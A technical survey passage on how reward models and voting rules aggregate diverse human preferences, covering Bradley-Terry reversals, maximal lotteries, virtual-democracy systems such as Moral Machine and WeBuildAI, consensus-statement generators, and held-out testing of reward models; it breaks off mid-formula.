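On the earlier deliberation data, in which groups of five ranked four statements, this program reversed 1.39% of pairs, compared with 17.51% for the Bradley-Terry fit. That is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about nine tenths of the reversals, though Nasipuri and colleagues call it a 16.12% reduction. The improvement was much smaller when they compressed the 768 features.

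| Features | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | All reversals, second program | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

At 150, 250 and 500 features, the program reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley-Terry did, although in smaller trials of 100 questions it reversed slightly fewer at 25, 50 and 75 features. The program gives the same penalty for reversing a three-to-two majority as for reversing a unanimous choice by five people, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss counts every respondent. The program's weights therefore depend only on majorities, so the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues applies to them. An obvious change to try is a larger penalty for unanimous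 pairs.

All these figures come from the pairs used in the fitting. The 500 questions in each trial give only 1,500 independent score gaps, three per question. With 768 weights to adjust, a model could match many of those gaps one by one without learning anything that applies to a new statement. The Bradley-Terry fit also used a general-purpose solver that stopped after at most 100 iterations, so it may not have reached its best weights. A developer who cares about novel options should hold some questions out of the fitting and count reversals on those.

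### Comparing in every direction

A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy do this to meet the standard described earlier, unanimity over every possible direction of change. In symbols, if respondent i has weights vᵢ, the fitted weights w must satisfy, for every change x,

vᵢ · x > 0 for every i implies w · x > 0

They prove that a linear model meets this standard when the comparisons cover every direction equally and all have the same length, and at least two respondents have weights pointing in different directions. The result holds for the logistic loss and a broad family of similar losses.

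The proof assumes the data are symmetric, meaning that no direction has more or longer comparisons than another. For fitted weights of a given length, each respondent's loss then depends only on the angle between those weights and the respondent's own, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose the fitted weights w give a negative score to a change x that everyone welcomes. Adding a little of x to w, then stretching the result back to w's length, can reduce the angle to every respondent's weights. This lowers everyone's loss, so w was not the best fit.

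For the Bradley-Terry loss, the symmetry also determines where the fitted weights point. They lie along the average of the respondents' weights, after scaling each person's weights to length one. In the earlier example of blunt replies and sources, 60% of respondents had weights of (1, 1) and 40% had weights of (−1, 0). The average is

0.6 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) ≈ (0.02, 0.42)

The original fit gave bluntness a weight of 0.27 and sources a weight of zero, and it ranked everyone's favourite, reply d, last. The new weights rank d first and also match the majority on the three recorded pairs. To correct the ranking, the developer only needed comparisons in which bluntness and sources varied separately, and nobody had to see d.

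Covering every direction equally isn't enough if the comparisons differ in length. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with two respondents whose weights are almost opposite, so only a thin wedge of changes pleases both. The comparisons cover every direction equally but are slightly longer along one feature, which tilts the fitted weights just enough to reverse the ranking for some changes in the wedge. Dividing each difference in features by its length before calculating the loss fixes this, and it doesn't change which option a linear respondent prefers.

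Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data. Suppose 51% of respondents care only about the first feature and 49% only about the second. Consistency requires the model to give the second feature no weight, but the fitted weights are in the ratio 51 to 49. The model therefore scores a change that adds 1 unit of the first feature and removes 1.1 units of the second as worse, although the majority prefers it. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that consistency is desirable here, because it would shift all the influence to the other group if two people in a hundred changed sides. A blend seems more reasonable for a reward model, which can give both groups some of what they want, than for an election to a single office.

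This is the only repair so far whose guarantee covers novel options, but its conditions are hard to meet. With two features, 18 comparisons spaced ten degrees apart would cover the plane, since reversing a comparison covers the opposite direction. The number needed for the same spacing grows exponentially with the number of features, and many directions in an embedding may not correspond to any readable text. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They suggest checking the recorded differences for underrepresented directions, then giving the comparisons in those directions more weight or collecting more of them.

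"Equal coverage" also depends on the units. If the developer measures warnings in tens of words instead of counting them, directions that were evenly spaced no longer are. The guarantee also still assumes that respondents' preferences are linear, even for options far from any they have seen.

### Discounting near-duplicates

Adding paraphrases of an answer can change which option comes first, whether the answer is weak, as shown earlier, or strong. In the earlier population, 60% of respondents rank three options x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x. Suppose the system writes extra paraphrases of y, and respondents are evenly split between any two versions. If every reply appears equally often in the comparisons, the Borda scores that determine the unrestricted fit are as follows.

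| Versions of y | Score of x | Score of each version of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.567 |

With four versions, y falls behind x, although nobody's preferences have changed. The lead for y comes from everyone preferring it to z, but comparisons with z become rarer as paraphrases are added.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. The developer gives each reply a weight equal to the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other reply on the list. The developer can estimate these shares by drawing random points in the space and finding the reply nearest to each. The loss on each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of its two replies. If x, y and z each account for a third of the space, four versions of y that split its third equally get a weight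 of one twelfth each, and the scores return to 0.567 and 0.633.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that this makes the fit robust to approximate clones. If a new reply is close enough to an existing one, the two receive nearly the same score, and the other replies' scores hardly change. The proof assumes that preferences change gradually across the space and that the model can give each reply its own score.

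This weighting depends on how distance is measured. An instruction to spray the nest at midday and an instruction not to may differ by one word and be close together in an embedding, even though they are opposites. The guarantee also covers only near-copies that respondents have compared, so it doesn't determine how a model should score a reply that is far from all the others. The weighting doesn't restore unanimity either. In the six-reply example, every reply had one near-copy, so the weights would be equal and the fit and its reversal would not change.

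### Asking each person a second question

Some information is missing from the data no matter how the developer weights them. For example, if each person answers only one question, an indifferent population and a strongly divided one can produce the same even split between replies P and Q.

Asking each person a second question about the same trade-off between steps and warnings can distinguish indifference from strong preferences that are evenly split. If people are indifferent, their two answers match half the time. If everyone has a strong preference, with a gap of three points between the scores, each person picks their preferred option about 95% of the time, and their two answers match about 91% of the time. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, because the totals for each question are 50–50 in both cases.

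This matters if the developer cares how evenly benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one reply that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together. For one person from each half, the product is 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second. They report that, in linear models, one comparison per person can't identify the better reply by such a standard, while two per person reveal the full distribution of respondents' weights under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three replies can also reveal more than pairwise choices do, and the time they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel.

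A developer who knows that distribution could also work out what share of people would like a new reply, and how much, without first settling on one set of weights. But the two questions must together cover the features that matter. If tone never varies in any comparison, a second question about steps and warnings won't show what anyone thinks of a rude reply.

### Keeping the pairwise preferences

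A single score per option can't represent a cycle, so a developer might keep the pairwise preferences and choose at random when they conflict. The margin of x over y is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that the average margin of the lottery's pick over any option is zero or more.

Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y, 70% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer z to x. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The maximal lottery picks x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. Its average margin against x is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0, as are its average margins against y and z. When one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the five-reply example it would always pick M, which no weighted sum of the features could rank first. The lottery never picks an option if there is another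 listed option that everyone prefers to it.

Halpern and colleagues also report that exact copies don't disturb a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. If people very slightly prefer one paraphrase to another, that preference counts the same as any other.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. The developer trains a preference model to predict what share of people would prefer one reply over another. The language model then learns by playing against versions of itself, and wins when the preference model predicts that most people would prefer its reply. Training aims for an equilibrium, a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average. For one prompt and a fixed list of replies, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

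How well such a rule serves people depends on how much they benefit from each option, which comparisons only partly reveal. Theorists measure the worst case by distortion, which is the average benefit of the best option divided by that of the rule's pick, in the population where this ratio is largest. The usual model puts each person's benefit from an option between 0 and 1 and assumes that a difference of t in benefit creates a Bradley-Terry score gap of βt, so a larger β means less noisy answers.

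Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that with many voters the Borda and Copeland rules both have a distortion of at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Earlier work had shown only that the figure for Borda grows no faster than β². The bound for maximal lotteries is half as large. Dividing 1 by each bound gives the share of the best possible average benefit that the rule is sure to deliver.

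| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.5 | Share guaranteed by Borda or Copeland | Share guaranteed by maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 46% | 92% |
| 4 | 88% | 24% | 48% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 20% |

The guarantees get worse as people answer more reliably, that is, as β grows. When answers are noisy, a strong preference produces a more lopsided vote than a weak one, so the votes contain some information about strength. But when β is large, someone who mildly prefers an option votes for it almost as reliably as someone who badly needs it.

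According to Halpern and colleagues, no rule can do much better than maximal lotteries for large β if each person contributes one comparison. Part of the advantage comes from choosing at random. Alipour and Goyal show that when β is large, any rule that always picks the same option from the same votes, using pairwise votes rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less. None of the three upper bounds depends on the number of options, which is encouraging for open-ended lists. Choosing the option with the most first places is much worse, because its distortion can grow with the length of the list until it reaches roughly e^β/2.

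All these guarantees assume that the rule has the true share of votes for every pair. Nobody has voted on a novel reply, so its shares have to come from the preference model, which extends recorded comparisons to new replies through their features, just as a reward model does. The preference model can represent cycles, but it has no more information about reply D, which has four steps and no warnings, than the models that disagreed about it at the start.

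Small prediction errors can also have large effects. If a new reply v joins the cycle of x, y and z, the lottery always picks v when the preference model predicts that 51% of people would prefer it to each of the others, and never picks it when the prediction is 49%. The penalty for moving away from the original language model makes this change more gradual, and Halpern and colleagues report that the welfare guarantee still holds relative to policies that stay equally close to the original. However, a stronger penalty makes the system's replies depend more on the original model and less on people's votes.

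## Modelling each respondent, then holding a vote

A developer can also keep respondents separate until the last step, by fitting a model to each person's answers, using it to predict how that person would rank novel options, and then applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, call this virtual democracy, because the models act as "virtual voters". The developer has to choose the voting rule openly, whereas a single model fitted to everyone's pooled answers ranks options by something close to their Borda scores without anyone having chosen that rule. The drawback is that the developer has to predict each person's votes, often from only a few answers.

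### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early system of this kind with data from the Moral Machine website. The site asks visitors to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, each of which kills a different group. The dataset has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. Each outcome has 23 features, which cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 kinds (such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of victims.

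The system works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. **Learning.** The developer fits a list of weights βᵢ to each person's answers.
3. **Summarisation.** The developer averages everyone's weights into a single list, β̄.
4. **Aggregation.** When the car faces a dilemma, the system applies a voting rule to the rankings that the averaged model predicts for the available outcomes.

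The individual models are close relatives of the Bradley-Terry model. They use the cumulative normal distribution Φ in place of the logistic function:

P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Step 3 is there for speed, because a car with a split second to act can't consult 1.3 million models.

Visitors gave an average of 14 answers each, fewer than the number of features. A person's answers therefore leave some of their weights undetermined, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few for truly accurate models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Other people's answers then help to estimate the undetermined weights, which improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. The assumption also makes each virtual voter a little more like the average person.

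Since the car could face any list of outcomes, the predictions for different lists have to agree with one another. Noothigattu and colleagues call them consistent if deleting the extra options from the predicted rankings of a longer list gives exactly the predicted rankings of the shorter one. For example, suppose a model gives a 40% chance to the ranking x, y, z, a 30% chance to y, z, x and a 30% chance to z, x, y. The first and last rank x above y, so when x and y are the only options, the model must give x over y a 70% chance. This rules out cases in which the presence of z changes how someone compares x with y.

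A voting rule can pick a different winner when losing options are removed, even if each predicted ranking keeps the remaining options in the same order. Suppose half of the predicted rankings are x, u, v, y, w and the other half are y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x, by an average of 3 points to 2.5 for y. If u and v are unavailable, the rankings shrink to x, y, w and y, w, x, and y wins by 1.5 points to 1. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda and Copeland rules never switch winners this way when applied to the system's averaged model.

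### Why the voting rules agree

They also prove a more surprising theorem about voting rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never penalize an option for rising in people's rankings. These rules include the Borda count, the Copeland rule, choosing the option with the most first places, and most other familiar rules. Applied to the averaged model, every such rule picks the option with the highest average score, β̄ · x, or at least puts it in a tie for first.

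The voting rules agree because of the averaging in step 3, so their agreement does not show that the choice of rule is unimportant. The averaged model gives each option one score and adds random noise of the same size to all of them. If x has a higher score than y, any ranking with x above y is at least as likely as the same ranking with x and y swapped. The model no longer contains groups of people with opposing views, which different voting rules could resolve differently.

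The voting rules disagree again if each respondent's model supplies a separate ballot. In the earlier population, where 60% rank three options x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x, the Borda count picks y but the Copeland rule picks x. Suppose the models of the 60% score x, y and z at 3, 2 and 0, and those of the 40% score them at 0, 3 and 2. The average scores are 1.8 for x, 2.4 for y and 0.8 for z, so every rule picks y from the averaged model.

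Averaging is therefore itself a voting rule, and an odd one. If the developer triples the scores of the 60%, nobody's ranking changes, but the averages become 5.4 for x and 4.8 for y, and x wins. Under this model, large weights mean that a person's answers are easy to predict, not necessarily that the person cares more. Someone who follows a simple rule without exception can thus count for more than someone who finds the dilemmas hard.

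Kahng and colleagues, who include two of the system's designers, say much the same. They call the choice of rule a "nonissue" only under that implementation, and warn that the summary may significantly reduce accuracy.

Replacing the individual models with their average rarely changed the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1% with ten. This agreement doesn't show whether the 1.3 million individual models were right, because nobody knows what the people they represent would have chosen in the test dilemmas, and nobody asked those people to judge the system's choices.

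Simulated voters, whose true weights are known, allow a rough check of the learning step. With 20 voters, five options and ten features, the models gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, those figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The real data had fewer answers per person and more features, but it also had over a million voters, so many individual errors should cancel out.

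### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority gets its way when a developer averages people's weights. They assume that there are two groups, that everyone within a group has the same weights, and that both lists of weights have length one. They also assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then

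(angle between the average and the majority's weights) / (angle between the two groups' weights)

Working this out for a few cases gives the following shares.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 28.3% | 39.0% |
| 120° | 67% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

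The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. The same formula applies to a pooled Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons in every direction, because its fitted weights also point in the direction of the average of people's scaled weights.

Dishonest answers make things worse. Suppose 60% of people care only about the first of two features, with weights (1, 0), and 40% care only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If the majority reports weights of about (0.75, −0.67) instead, the average is about (0.45, 0), and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always win this way, whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach a stable state, in which neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every time.

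The strategic part of the argument seems less worrying for the Moral Machine than for a small committee. Visitors to the website answered dilemmas and never stated their weights, and one person among 1.3 million had almost no influence to exploit.

The concern about honest answers is harder to dismiss, but proportionality is a demanding standard. If the two groups held a separate vote on each pair, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging is generous to the minority by comparison. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would also give the majority everything. Feffer and colleagues discuss only one method that is both proportional and safe from manipulation, which is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences. They concede that many people would find this unacceptable for momentous decisions, and suggest that deliberation between the groups may be needed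 as well as a better formula.

### Virtual voters at a food charity

The averaging step is unnecessary when there are fewer voters and more time to decide. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses a recipient from several hundred organisations, such as food pantries and shelters. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many of the donors are.

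The 23 voters were the charity's staff, volunteers and donors, and people from recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since they last received a donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear model to each person's answers after finding that neural networks and decision trees predicted less well.

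Participants could also write their own scoring rules as a second model, alongside the one fitted to their answers. The 15 who completed every session saw graphs of both models and the cases where the models' results differed from each other or from the participant's answers. They then picked the model that represented them better, without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

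Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 participants. The fitted models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. Individual results ranged from 94% for an employee of one recipient organisation to 56% for a volunteer whose fitted model did little better than chance, although that volunteer's own rules predicted 80%. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the charity's models at about 90%, which looks optimistic for this group.

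One participant chose his written rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that she favoured poorer areas when writing rules but concentrated on travel time when comparing recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She chose the fitted model. People's moral judgements also vary from day to day. Here they varied with the method of asking, so a developer who builds only one kind of model may never notice the conflict.

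For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all the participants wanted the groups to have unequal influence. Their average proposal gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three of the 23 models represent staff members and six represent donors, so each staff member's vote counts about eight times as much as a donor's. A pooled model would have needed a similar decision about weights, but that decision would have been easier to overlook.

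Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Virtual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are good results for the charity, which wanted to spread donations more evenly, but a system could achieve them without predicting anybody's vote correctly. The direct evidence of faithfulness is the test on new comparisons, which checks the individual models one pair at a time. In a trial of the software, participants did choose among the final recommendations. They generally thought the process was fair, but seven of them asked to see each group's first choice, which was often missing from the top twelve. One would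 expect this from a Borda count, which favours options that many people rank fairly high.

The charity's dispatcher still makes the final decision, and almost all participants approved of this. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a particular organisation love peaches and make peach pies.

### Which rules survive prediction errors

If a model predicts 83% of a person's choices, about one predicted choice in six is wrong. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules still give the result that people's true rankings would have given. They assume that each predicted ranking σ is a scrambled version of the person's true ranking σ*, with probability

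P(σ) ∝ φ^d(σ, σ*)

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of error. In this model, called the Mallows model, errors become rarer the further apart two options are in the true ranking. Two options next to each other in that ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ).

Suppose 55% of a large group rank three recipients in the order x, y, z and the other 45% rank them y, z, x. If φ is 0.25, the models correctly order adjacent recipients in a person's ranking 80% of the time, and the first and last 91% of the time.

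| Comparison | True share of votes | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 55% | 48% |
| x over z | 55% | 59% |
| y over z | 100% | 80% |

The true majority ranking is x, y, z, but the predicted one is y, x, z. Supporters of x rank y just below it, so the models often swap the two. Opponents of x rank y first and x last, so the models rarely swap them. The errors therefore don't cancel, and asking more people only makes the wrong result more certain.

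The Borda count puts the options in the same order whether it uses the true or the predicted rankings. On the true rankings, y averages 1.45 points, x 1.10 and z 0.45. On the predicted rankings, they average 1.32, 1.07 and 0.61. A prediction that swaps two neighbouring options in one person's ranking moves only one point from one to the other, which matters little if the gap between their totals is large.

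Kahng and colleagues prove that if the average Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. How far apart the scores must be depends on how accurate the models are. But for any rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and any amount of error in the Mallows model, they prove that there are groups with clear majorities whose ranking the errors will probably reverse. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made mistakes mainly between options with similar scores. When the true rankings clustered around a single order, it made no mistakes for φ up to 0.3, the level at which the models order neighbouring options correctly 77% of the time.

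This is a good practical reason to use the Borda count, and the charity uses it. But the theorem compares each rule only with its own result on the true rankings. In the example above, the Borda count reliably puts y first although 55% of people prefer x, so its reliability doesn't help someone who thinks x should win.

The proof also assumes that voters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for novel options. If none of the models has a feature for whether a food pantry owns a refrigerator, all of them will overrate pantries without one when a donation of milk arrives, and no voting rule can correct an error they all share.

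### Predicting agreement with written statements

A list of eight or 23 features is enough to describe food donations and car crashes but not statements of opinion, which can differ in countless ways. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write statements that a small group might agree on and another to predict each member's reaction.

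People in Britain, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A model with 70 billion parameters used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then scored how likely each person was to agree with each candidate, given the question and that person's opinion. The system combined the members' scores, picked the best candidate and showed it to the group, along with statements from other methods.

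Bakker and colleagues use a single reward model, but it can model individuals because its score depends on the opinion it is given. It can therefore make predictions for someone who has never compared anything, which the Moral Machine system and WeBuildAI can't do. To train it, they had each person rate six statements and converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons.

To combine the scores u₁, …, uₙ, they used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

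W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied people. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0, the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and the lowest score as α grows without limit. Suppose four people would give statement P scores of 6, 6, 6 and 1, and would all give statement Q a 4. P has the higher average (4.75 to 4), but Q has the higher geometric mean (4 to 3.83) and the higher lowest score (4 to 1).

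In practice the choice made no reliable difference to people's average or lowest agreement. One possible reason is that the training data can't be used to compare one person's scores with another's. The reward model learned only from each person's own comparisons between statements, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores would fit the data equally well. If the model added 4 to both scores of the person who dislikes P, their scores would be 5 for P and 8 for Q. The lowest score would then favour P, at 5 to 4. The average would still favour P by 0.75 points, so the average is a safer choice for scores learned this way.

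The people whose votes this system had predicted did go on to judge its statements. More than 70% of the time, they preferred them to statements from language models that had only been given a prompt, and more than 65% of the time, to the best opinion written by a person. The system also did significantly better than a version that wrote statements in the same way but skipped the final ranking, so the predicted votes must have contained information about statements that nobody had seen. In another test, the system secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result.

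These win rates measure the whole system, including the quality of the writing, so they don't show how often the reward model correctly predicted an individual's choice. They also come from relatively attentive people. Bakker and colleagues had participants in the evaluations rate every statement twice, and kept only the 1,164 of 1,687 people whose two sets of ratings agreed well enough.

Bakker and colleagues took more care than most to test on unfamiliar material. They sorted 2,922 questions into topics by computer and kept 14 whole topics, with 302 questions, out of the training data. People then judged statements on those topics in separate sessions. This is a harder test than holding out random questions, because a model trained on a question about taxing junk food is more likely to do well on one about taxing sugary drinks. The test still covers only British policy questions, and the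 researchers had removed any that seemed likely to provoke extreme views.

### A simulated election

The Habermas Machine, which many of the same researchers built next, replaces the welfare formula with a vote. Its personalised reward model predicts how each member of a group would rank the candidate statements, and the system picks a winner by the Schulze method. The members then rank several statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses those criticisms to write new candidates.

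The Schulze method follows the majority ranking if there is one, and it resolves cycles in favour of the stronger majorities. Suppose seven people prefer x to y by five votes to two, y to z by five to two, and z to x by four to three. The method compares each pair of options by the strongest chain of victories in each direction, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its weakest victory. The chain from x through y to z has a strength of five, while z's direct win over x has a strength of four, so x ranks above z and the final ranking is x, y, z.

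The election has an advantage over the welfare formula because it uses only the order of each person's scores, so adding a constant to someone's scores doesn't change the result. But the Schulze method satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and Kahng and colleagues name it among the rules whose results prediction errors can systematically distort. Their proof concerns large groups, and in a group of five, random prediction errors are a bigger problem. The table below gives the chance that the predicted majority on a single pair matches the real one, if the model predicts each person's choice independently and with equal accuracy.

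| Real vote | Each prediction 75% accurate | Each prediction 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 79% | 95% |
| 3 to 2 | 62% | 78% |

A simulated election is thus much better at finding statements that nearly everyone likes than at settling close contests. This makes it much more suitable for a system meant to find common ground than for one meant to decide disputed questions.

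The real rankings are an important safeguard, because the group can reject the statement that the simulated election put first. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals in 2,710 elections drawn from these rankings. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that participants in experiments involving 5,734 people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. As with the earlier system, this result evaluates the statements directly and the predicted votes only indirectly.

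Language models can also help when people have already ranked some statements and a new one arrives. Without features, the new statement could go anywhere in anyone's ranking, as Chevaleyre and colleagues showed. A language model that has read a person's opinion can predict whether they would prefer the new statement to the one in the middle of their ranking, then to the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Three predictions are enough to place a new statement among seven old ones. But if each prediction is right 83% of the time, as the food charity's models were on average, all three will be right only 57% of the time, and a mistake in the first one puts the statement in the wrong half. Comparing the new statement with all seven takes more predictions but makes a single mistake less damaging.

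### Choosing a list of statements

A group with opposing views may have no common ground worth stating. Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced and Boehmer and colleagues later extended, is a method for finding a short list of statements that represents different parts of the group in proportion to their size. It uses a language model to predict how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and to write a statement that a given set of people would like.

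Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The procedure first looks for the statement that gets the highest rating from its 20th-keenest supporter. It assigns that statement to its 20 keenest supporters, sets them aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80 people. If the language model performed both tasks perfectly, no group of 20 could find another statement, written or unwritten, that every member would rate higher than any member rated their assigned statement. A group of 20 with unusual views therefore gets its own statement, whereas a single election might have ignored the group.

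The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those that nobody has written, but it depends on how well the language model performs its tasks. Boehmer and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for a model that performs them approximately. These still require a limit on the model's errors, and a developer can estimate those errors only by asking people about a sample of statements.

In Fish and colleagues' survey on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that the list of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". This is strong evidence that the list was acceptable. Checking the guarantee itself would be harder, because it would require searching for a statement that some 20 people would all have preferred, and then asking them.

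## Testing reward models on unfamiliar options

A developer can learn a good deal about how a model extrapolates without collecting new judgments. The usual method is to hide some of the recorded comparisons, fit the model to the rest and count how many hidden answers it predicts correctly. But if the developer hides comparisons at random, the test covers only options like those in the training data, so it couldn't distinguish the three models that disagreed about reply D in the shed example.

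Holding out a whole family of options is a harder test. The family might be every reply without warnings, every question about insects, or everything that one language model wrote. The developer has to remove every comparison involving the family from the training data, along with close paraphrases of its members. Bakker and colleagues did something similar when they held back 14 whole topics. The test measures how well the model performs under one kind of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the options a model was fitted on and those it is used on. It can't measure performance on families that nobody thought to collect, so it makes sense to hold out several families in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average.

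The families need to be fairly large. With 100 independent pairs, a model that guesses at random will get 41 or fewer right about one time in 20, and that score could easily be mistaken for a real failure. With 400 pairs, it will get 183 (46%) or fewer right about as often.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

The model may have learned nothing useful about the family, so its accuracy falls towards the 50% expected from guessing. It may be relying on a surface cue, such as length, that happened to be correlated with the preferred replies in the training data. Or it may systematically reverse the respondents' preferences, which pushes accuracy well below 50%.

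Accuracy alone often doesn't show which of these outcomes occurred. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred reply is the longer one in six preference datasets. In the three helpfulness datasets, the figures were 59% (Anthropic Helpful), 56% (HelpSteer3) and 56% (UltraFeedback). In the three harmlessness datasets, where a short refusal may often be the better reply, they were 43% (Anthropic Harmless), 38% (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 34% (RAIL).

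A model that always picked the longer reply would therefore score about 59% on Anthropic Helpful, which looks like modest skill, and 34% on RAIL, which looks like systematic reversal. On a test with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, it would score 50%, the same as guessing. The developer has to split the test pairs by the suspected cue and calculate accuracy for each group to find out what the model is doing.

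### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller one (the teacher). Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher with about one billion parameters learned from half of a dataset's original labels, then labelled the other half for an eight-billion-parameter student. Le and colleagues tested the student on new pairs from the same dataset and on two other datasets covering the same broad quality. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

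| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large student with anchoring | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

The ordinary student does fine on the dataset it was trained on, but on Anthropic Helpful it does little better than guessing and worse than a rule that always picks the longer reply. The teacher's mistakes explain only part of this, because a large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reached 72.6%. Averaged over all the cross-dataset tests, changing datasets lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with original labels, and using the teacher's labels lowered it by about another 1.2.

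Anchoring is the remedy that Le and colleagues propose. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the student for drifting away from it:

total loss = preference loss + λ × D

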